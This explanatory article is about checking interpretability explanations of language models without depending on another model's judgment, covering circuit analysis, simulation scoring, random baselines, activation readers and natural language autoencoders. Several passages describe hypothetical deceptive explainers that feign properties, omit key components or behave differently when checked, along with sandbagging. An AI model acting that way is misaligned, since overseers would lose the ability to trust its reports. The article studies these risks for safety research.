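# Validating interpretability findings without relying on language-model judgment

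## How language models came to check explanations of language models

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, one variety of it, tries to identify which internal parts produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Researchers pursue it partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety. Developers judge language models, the text-producing networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by their outputs, but a model can produce acceptable outputs for bad reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists deceiving users, deliberately underperforming on tests and tailoring answers to the user's beliefs among the behaviours that studying outputs alone may miss.

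Since 2023, language models have written many of the explanations in interpretability research, and the same or other models have graded them. Whether these grades can count as evidence depends on what the models are grading.

### The running example

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" as the next word than to "John". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model does it.

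A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer of the network updates these lists. The numbers at one internal point on one input are an activation. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of simpler units called neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens. At position t, a head computes a weight A(t, s) for each position s up to and including t, then adds the sum of A(t, s) · W · x(s) over those positions to the list at t. Here x(s) is the activation at position s and W is a matrix fixed by training. A head "attends to" a token when its weight on that token is large. Explaining a head means explaining where it attends and what it copies from there.

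Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Class of head | Role in completing the sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Write a record of the first "John" into the position of the word after it |
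| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", attend back to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction Heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using the record that the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name Mover Heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
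| Negative Name Mover Heads | Attend to names as the Name Mover Heads do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Take over the copying when the regular Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The evidence for these roles is mostly measurements. For example, to test whether the three Name Mover Heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a name and checked whether that name came out among the five most likely next tokens. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

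Heads are convenient units because the architecture already defines them, but concepts often do not match such parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature here is a direction in the activations that researchers claim represents something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. To separate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The features in the dictionary have no labels, so somebody still has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and work out what it represents.

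### Why models took over the work

Five researchers worked out the IOI circuit in a small model, on a task they chose partly because a simple procedure solves it. They still left out several checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time, and they did not investigate the neuron blocks in detail. Bereska and Gavves judge that tracing a model's computation by hand quickly becomes infeasible as models grow. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers even more to explain. Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has extracted millions of features from a production model. Spending just one minute on each of a million features, which is too short to test any of them, would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

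OpenAI responded by automating both the describing and the grading. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what makes a neuron active, then score the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and described the explanations as imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested them and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The method has three roles, which can be filled by one model or several. The target model, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call the subject model in *Automated Interpretability*, is the network under study. The explainer proposes an explanation, and the judge grades it.

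By 2026 explainers were also running their own experiments. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 studied one circuit component at a time, formed hypotheses and chose which experiments to run next. The system made 6,382 tool calls over six published circuits, about 14 for each component analysis. GPT-5 then compared its descriptions with those that human researchers had published. Other recent methods train a model to translate activations directly into text. Barez, who prefers explicit hypotheses, objects that this leaves open the question of ground truth for interpretability, meaning what the correct answer would be independently of the method. He proposes asking whether an explanation helps an expert catch the model's errors.

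### The circle

People want explanations of a model to help them judge whether they can trust it, and an explanation can do that only if it is correct. If the reason for calling it correct is a language model's grade, the evidence about the target model is no stronger than the evidence that the judge grades well. If the judge and target are the same model, the argument is strictly circular. If they are different models, the argument leads to a regress, because the judge's reliability also needs support, which must eventually come from something other than another model's opinion.

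The difficulty concerns model judgment, meaning a language model's opinion used as evidence. Measurements made on a model don't raise this difficulty, since anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can recompute how often it scores "Mary" above "John". Removing model judgment from a check does not guarantee that the check is good. In 2023, when interpretability tools were mostly operated by hand, Dana wrote from a research training programme that interpretability was supposed to produce trust in models, but few people had reason to trust its tools. Dana asked readers whether they would trust the IOI circuit.

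The circle takes two forms, which need different remedies. One is shared error: explainer and judge have the same blind spots. Suppose that an explainer is wrong about 20 components in 100, and that a judge lets through one wrong explanation in ten. If the judge's lapses are unrelated to the explainer's, two wrong explanations survive. If the judge misses exactly what the explainer missed, all 20 survive, and the record shows perfect agreement. (The numbers are invented.)

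Haklay and colleagues found a concrete source of such overlap. Claude listed the IOI circuit's heads by layer and number, along with their published roles, when asked about the circuit without any experimental results. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of direct recall. The two models may therefore agree about IOI partly because both were trained on the same literature. Memory does not seem to explain everything, since accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results and the scrambled share passed 70%. Below that share, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the model relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

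The other form is dishonesty, where the explainer has reason to mislead. Sharkey and colleagues mention training methods that give models an incentive to feign particular properties to pass an evaluation. A model trained this way might produce explanations that hide the property an evaluator is looking for. Haklay and colleagues' experiments concern memory and guessing, so they don't address this possibility. A judge with different training, or a sample of human grades, can reduce shared error, but neither helps much against dishonesty, because an explainer could describe 999 components accurately and still mislead about the one that matters.

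### Five steps of a check

Checking an explanation involves five steps: proposing a claim, turning it into a test, choosing the test inputs, scoring the outcome, and deciding what the outcome shows beyond the test. A language model's judgment can be used at each step. One example of a claim is that GPT-2 small completes a sentence about one person giving something to another because its Name Mover Heads copy the recipient's name.

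An explainer that had seen only sentences beginning "When Mary and John" might generate the false explanation that the heads copy whichever name comes first. Testing it on sentences beginning "When John and Mary" would reveal the error.

Disabling the Name Mover Heads and checking whether the model fails is not a sufficient test of the original claim. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, the logit difference (the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one) fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Mover Heads took over. A judge that relied on this test alone would reject a claim that other evidence supports.

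The choice of inputs can also make an inaccurate claim look correct. Ordinary IOI sentences mention Mary, the correct answer, only once, so they cannot separate "copies the name of the person who is not the giver" from "copies the name that occurs only once". When Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small scored the giver's name above hers in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect. The first claim fits the ordinary sentences but needs correcting to fit the altered ones.

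Scoring also leaves room for judgment. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy on the task as 79.7%. The two figures are compatible because the higher one compares only the two names and ignores every other word the model might produce. Scoring a written explanation leaves more room for judgment. A judge might accept "attends to Mary's name" as a full description of a Name Mover Head, but the phrase fits the Negative Name Mover Heads equally well, and those push the answer the other way. The published answer that a judge uses as a reference may also be doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, is labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, but Haklay and colleagues found that it gave the previous token its highest attention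 in only 42% of cases across 150 ordinary texts.

The last step is to draw a conclusion from the result, and that conclusion can go beyond the evidence. The IOI circuit on its own achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference, but this does not show that its 26 heads are the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56. A conclusion about larger models would go further beyond the evidence, because in GPT-2 medium some of the heads that directly influence the output do not attend to the two names at all.

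### Proposing a claim and testing it

Later steps can catch a bad proposal, so it does less harm than a bad judgment in those steps. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, and they regret how often the field has confused hypotheses with validated findings. On this view, a claim can come from an expert, a language model or a lucky guess, provided the remaining steps do not depend on its source. In practice, this means someone other than the explainer sets the test and the inputs, and the score is a measured quantity.

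Testing can catch an explainer's false claims, but it won't reveal what the explainer left out. If an explainer never mentions the Backup Name Mover Heads, no test of its other claims will expose the gap. Omission would also be the easiest tactic for a dishonest explainer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many plausible stories can rationalise any behaviour after the fact. An explainer that keeps revising its story until one version passes may also succeed by luck, unless the final test uses fresh inputs.

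Current systems often lack the required independence. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had a single model propose a hypothesis about a component, plan the test, write the code and decide whether the result supported the hypothesis. They tried four models on 84 small networks with known circuits, and left out IOI because the models might have memorised it. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Failures came more often at later steps, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed or hypotheses left unresolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans of the four, yet only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. These results suggest that models are most dependable at proposing hypotheses, the step where mistakes do the least harm.

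Some claims can be tested without a judge. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads, reasoning that if two heads do the same job, the swap should barely change the model's output. They then scored how well different groupings of heads matched these measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's own groupings scored 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. Anyone can recompute these scores, but they measure only whether heads belong together, not whether the description of a group is right.

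Some reliance on model judgment may still be acceptable for claims in words. People trust a thermometer without knowing how it works once someone has compared it with known temperatures, and Khan and colleagues similarly compared their model judges with people. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded the explanations, and only the lower grade counted. Two people then graded a sample covering 17 components. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Between models and people, it was 0.76 for descriptions of single components and 0.80 for descriptions of the whole task. Between the two people, it was 0.83 and 0.96, respectively.

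The result is respectable, but the task was narrow. The judges had the correct description to compare against, which nobody has for a newly discovered circuit, and the sample came from small artificial networks. Calibration on larger and more varied samples could put a bound on shared error. It offers much less protection against dishonesty, because a model that training has rewarded for passing evaluations may behave differently when it is being checked.

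## Explanations graded by a language model

A language-model judge can grade an explanation by reading it and giving an opinion, as GPT-5 did with Claude's descriptions of circuits. It can also use the explanation to make predictions, which researchers compare with measurements. Predictions are better evidence because they can be wrong even when the judge finds the explanation plausible. OpenAI's 2023 method for explaining neurons relied on predictions, and many later scores for neurons and features build on it.

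### Simulation scoring

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, OpenAI ran the model on 50,000 pieces of text and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using the label and some text, but not the real activations, to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

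Suppose that the label is "days of the week" and that two different simulators make predictions for the same six tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| Token | Real activation | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lunch | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Write a for a real activation, p for a predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages. The score is then

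r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

For simulator A this comes to 54 / √(56 × 67.5), or 0.88. For simulator B it comes to 60 / √(56 × 66), or 0.99.

The predictions are a model's judgment, while the real activations and the arithmetic are measurements. Simulator B scored higher with the same label and neuron because it guessed that a neuron for weekdays might also respond to mealtimes, which are not in the label. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object to simulation scoring for this reason, since a high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. The real activations still limit the simulator's influence. If the neuron did not respond to weekdays, the correlation would not be high, however confident the simulator was in the label.

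A correlation doesn't show whether the neuron's activity affects what the model writes. OpenAI therefore also tried ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs. Let D(sim) be the average change this makes to the model's next-token probabilities, and D(mean) the change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. The ablation score is 1 − D(sim)/D(mean). If the predictions shift the output by 0.01 and the average shifts it by 0.04, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the label is no more useful than the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the two methods, but it took a lot of compute. OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

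OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores also fell steeply as the model being explained got larger.

OpenAI then looked for better units than single neurons. It started from a random direction in the activations, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In one layer, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the new directions. The model may use these directions in its computation, but the higher score alone can't establish that, because the procedure optimised them to fit the simulator's predictions.

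### Detection and related scores

Predicting a number for every token is slow, and for SAE features much of the work is wasted because a typical feature is inactive on nearly all text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed that a good label should let a reader distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They introduced five scores that need less compute.

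| Score | What the scoring model does | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides from the label whether a text activates the feature | The decisions with the feature's real activity on each text |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens in a text fit the label | The decisions with the tokens that really activated the feature |
| Surprisal | Computes how probable a text is, given the label and given a stock label | The gain in probability on active and inactive texts |
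| Embedding | Converts the label and the texts into lists of numbers | The similarity of active and inactive texts to the label |
| Intervention | Computes how probable the label is, given text the target model wrote | Text written with the feature altered and text written normally |

Researchers usually report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. If the scoring model answers yes to eight of ten active texts and two of ten inactive ones, the AUROC is 0.8.

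Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, but its label is "the word 'bank'". The label can do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token. It does worse on detection if the inactive texts include some that use "bank" in the financial sense. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason. Fuzzing correlates best with simulation, since simulating a mostly inactive feature is largely a matter of finding its active tokens.

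Intervention scoring suits features that are hard to explain by describing the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that, when active, made the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. Intervention scoring measures a causal effect by altering a feature and observing the output, but a language model still scores how well the label fits the result. Embedding scores don't require a written verdict, and a fixed public encoder makes them repeatable, but they still depend on which texts the encoder represents as similar to the label.

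Scores also vary with the scorer's instructions. In the version of detection used in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, the prompt tells the model it is a meticulous linguistics researcher and asks for a 1 or a 0 for each text. The paper concludes that pipeline choices like these dominate the variance in scores, so a difference between two published scores may reflect the set-up more than the features.

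Often the same model is both explainer and scorer, as in *Group-SAE* (2024), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both. For example, a feature might be active on insurance letters, which the model classifies as legal prose. The model would label the feature "legal prose" and then apply that label to insurance letters when scoring. The label would score well if the sample contained few other legal texts, but a person reading it would think of contracts and statutes and be wrong about the feature.

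### Testing labels on new text

The sampled texts are a weakness even when the scorer reads every label correctly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring labels (0.8 or higher). For each label, they built one set of sentences containing words that fit the label, to see whether the neuron was active on them. They built a second set containing words that activated the neuron, to see whether those words fit the label.

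The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and 50% of the words that activated them fit the labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a Wednesday class but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56 for OpenAI's labels and 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so OpenAI's labels did contain information. Among the 300 labels, however, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 came from the top of the score range, which makes any relationship harder to see, but these are the labels that users of the method would have relied on.

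Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score well and still be wrong. OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it. The label will almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is false. Sampling from ordinary text mostly tests a label on what the neuron does respond to. To find the false half, someone has to write test sentences based on the label.

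Their second experiment tested whether the model uses the labeled neurons. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with 2024. Testing a neuron would mean running that prompt with the neuron's activation replaced by its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change to 2001. They made such swaps on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept, in tasks that involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

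On most tasks, neurons chosen by the score of their labels changed the output no more than randomly chosen neurons did. Labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects on every task, and this measure needed no language model to write or read a label. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for about 80% of the causal effect. Part of the failure is due to the neurons rather than the labels, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which altering a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

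In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues relied on model judgment only to choose the inputs. GPT-3.5 suggested words that fit each label and decided whether other words did. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the faulty ones. They then used the activations to determine the score. Some labels were still hard to test because their wording was vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and people can reasonably disagree about whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language, since its expressions have fixed meanings.

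### Random networks

A true label can still describe something that the target model never learned. To find out how often high scores arise without learning, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks whose weights were random numbers. A transformer is the type of network described earlier, with attention heads and neuron blocks. The researchers used the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

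- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers, so that no word had a stable representation.

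Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 sampled features from each SAE, then scored its own labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, and only the control's scores fell to near chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained model than to the control on standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

The result may arise because a random network still treats the word "Thursday" much the same way every time it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for "Thursday" and a language model can label it correctly. When the control removes this consistency, the scores collapse. Heap and colleagues also measured, without a language-model judge, how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. Many features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased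 in later layers, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract things.

So the labels for random networks may well be accurate, but a high average score does not show that the labels describe something the model computes. In smaller models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess in which trained and random networks gave different results. They recommend running the random baseline routinely and treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient.

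### The case for cheap scores

People who build these pipelines can reasonably defend them on cost. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labeling a million features at $200, far less than any group of human experts would charge. A cheap score lets researchers discard bad labels and compare methods. It can also guide revision. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, measuring the neuron's activations on them, and having GPT-4 revise the label based on the results. The revised label relies less on GPT-4's opinion than the first one did, because each round adds new measurements.

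OpenAI found that people preferred the explanations that scored well, which makes it somewhat less likely that high-scoring labels are ones only another language model could use. But human raters usually judge a label beside the texts that activate the neuron most, so they are no more able than the simulator to detect that the neuron stays inactive on "2001". Their agreement with the scores is evidence that a label reads as a fair summary of those texts, but it provides little evidence about other texts or about how the neuron affects the output.

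A low score is in some ways more informative than a high one, because it shows a problem with the label, the scorer or the unit, and a researcher can investigate which is at fault. A high score doesn't rule out any of the failures above, and a deceptive explainer could write labels that fit the sampled texts but omit the cases that matter.

### Models that read activations

Some newer methods skip the label and have a language model answer questions about an activation directly. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a second run of a language model, which then completes a prompt about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains the reading model on questions and answers about activations and inserts the activations of a whole text at once. (Natural language autoencoders, a related method, come with a different test, based on rebuilding the activation from the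 text.)

For such a reader to be useful, its answers should contain information that can't be inferred from the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this using questions from earlier evaluations of readers, about, for example, a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared the readers with a baseline, which was the same underlying model without the special training. The readers received the target's activations and the question, while the baseline received the original text and the question but no activations.

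| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, the trained reader's average accuracy over six kinds of question was exactly the same as that of a model that only read the text, and with Ministral it was lower. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has learned anything from the target's internals beyond what the text said.

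A reader might recover the text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether this approach could work by training a separate model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then giving only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question, but did worse on athletes' positions and sports. LIT may therefore work this way too, though the experiment does not prove that it does.

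To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, the researchers then trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes, such as favourite food and sport, matched what the name might suggest. In another, the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people. In a third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy, so that a reader could not predict them.

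LIT named the right country 72% of the time with the plausible biographies and 3% of the time with the shuffled ones. With the fantasy biographies, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned the facts. On the shuffled data, the readers' answers matched the original, unshuffled attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so the readers were inferring attributes from the names.

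The reverse experiment produced the same kind of error. Li and colleagues trained the reader, but not the target, on a set of fantasy people. The target therefore held no information about them for a faithful reader to report, but LIT still named the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. It named the "correct" country 12% of the time, which could be close to guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

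In the experiment where the reader and target had both learned the fantasy people, Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to find the attributes in the target's activations. It averaged about 25% on people it had not seen, roughly the same as LIT. The attributes may be hard to extract from these activations by any method, which would make a reader's failure to find them less surprising. The wrong answers are still a problem, because a reader that finds nothing should not answer from its own knowledge. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and larger readers could behave differently.

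The method has mostly failed so far with a reader from another model family, which researchers might choose for independence. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy was 20% or lower on every kind of question.

### Grading against published answers

Claims about whole circuits are harder to turn into predictions, so Haklay and colleagues started from explanations that human researchers had already published. Their agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, it could inspect attention, copy activations between prompts, and use a "logit lens", which computes the next-token probabilities an intermediate activation would give if the model stopped there. The agent considered three to five hypotheses in each round. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

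GPT-5, as judge, matched each of Claude's descriptions to one of the published roles for that circuit, which is easier than deciding whether a description is true. The circuits had between two and seven published groups, so a judge that picked at random would be right between 14% and 50% of the time if the groups were equally common. Haklay and colleagues also checked the grouping without a judge, by pairing Claude's groups with the published ones to maximize overlap and counting the components that agreed.

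The agent looked competitive with the human analyses, though it rarely matched them fully. A much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass, also looked competitive. Being able to test its own ideas did not consistently improve the agent's grades. Haklay and colleagues see this partly as a flaw in the grading, which ignores how a system reached its answer. In one experiment, the agent replaced the people in the IOI sentences with a company and its client to see whether a head depended on grammar or on the idea of giving. The single-pass system could not have run this test, but the agent received no credit for it.

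Claude's memory of the IOI paper is another reason the two systems might score alike. This memory was easy to miss because Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, although one from the single-pass system called a head a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published roles perfectly, even though Claude could recite them when asked. Claude did not claim to know the entity-tracking circuit, but it could still guess a procedure close to the published one without seeing any experiments.

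Neither system worked from memory alone, however. Accuracy fell in both when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

Besides the doubtful "previous-token head" label in Pythia-160M, Haklay and colleagues found that several heads in the entity-tracking circuit did not consistently behave as their published labels described. A judge that marks a system wrong for departing from such a label penalises it for an accurate observation.

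Haklay and colleagues' head-swapping score, by contrast, doesn't require a published answer. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. The researchers swapped each set in turn between two heads and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed over 40 examples. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

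A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. A head's silhouette score compares d(own), its average distance to the rest of its group, with d(other), its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (d(other) − d(own)) divided by the larger of the two distances. If d(own) is 0.1 and d(other) is 0.2, the score is 0.5. The table gives the score averaged over all heads and, for the two automated systems, over repeated runs.

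| Circuit and target model | Components | Published groups | Published grouping | Agent | Single pass | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
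| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The sixth circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to predict a year later than the one given, has eight heads, four neuron blocks and two published groups. Haklay and colleagues report no swap score for it.

Every published grouping beat the random ones, which suggests that the measure detects something real. The automated systems usually scored between the two. Their results varied considerably from run to run, and on the acronym circuit the best run of each reached 0.30, well above the published grouping. In four of the five circuits, runs with better swap scores also agreed more with the published groups, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. The correlation was only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. That circuit contains the doubtful previous-token head, so the problem could lie in either the swap score or the published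 groups.

Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. Even the published groupings score far below the maximum of 1, and one barely exceeds zero. Two heads in different layers may do the same job while reading and writing along different directions in the activations. Swapping their weights would then disrupt the model and make the heads look unrelated.

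## Explanations graded by reconstruction

Haklay and colleagues' head-swapping score needs no judge, but it can't show whether the words of a description are right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a way to score the words. They trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at a very similar design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

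### The round trip

Both models have the target model's architecture. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, which is inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and it estimates the original activation from these passages.

Let h be the activation and ĥ the estimate, both scaled to length 1. The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Training minimises the loss

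L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations from a large body of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the estimates are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and the FVE is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2. If training improves the estimates to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84. (The numbers are invented.)

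An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and, for each one, wrote a summary listing what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

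After that, training used no more summaries. The verbalizer wrote new explanations, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for those that led to low reconstruction error. The reconstructor trained on the same explanations. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start style. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the loss does not require

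Reconstruction error is measured without asking a model whether an explanation sounds right, and anyone can recompute it for the open models whose NLAs Anthropic released. However, the error depends on the reconstructor, which is itself a language model trained on the verbalizer's text. A low error shows that this reconstructor could use the text, but not what the text would mean to a person.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The fluent English comes from Claude's summaries and the penalty, and those summaries were guesses about what a model might be thinking.

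Chalnev describes two ways to score well without explaining anything. Because the reconstructor is a version of the target model, a verbalizer could simply guess the original input, which would put the reconstructor in nearly the same state. Anthropic's NLAs can't copy everything, since explanations are shorter than most of the texts, but they do sometimes quote whole sentences. The verbalizer could also work things out for itself. Given an activation from the middle of a sum, it might recover the question and solve it, leaving the reader unable to tell whether the target had reached the answer. (Li and colleagues found other readers of activations answering from their own knowledge.)

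Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can only show that a text identifies an activation. They imagine explaining an activation with two claims, that it responds to words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

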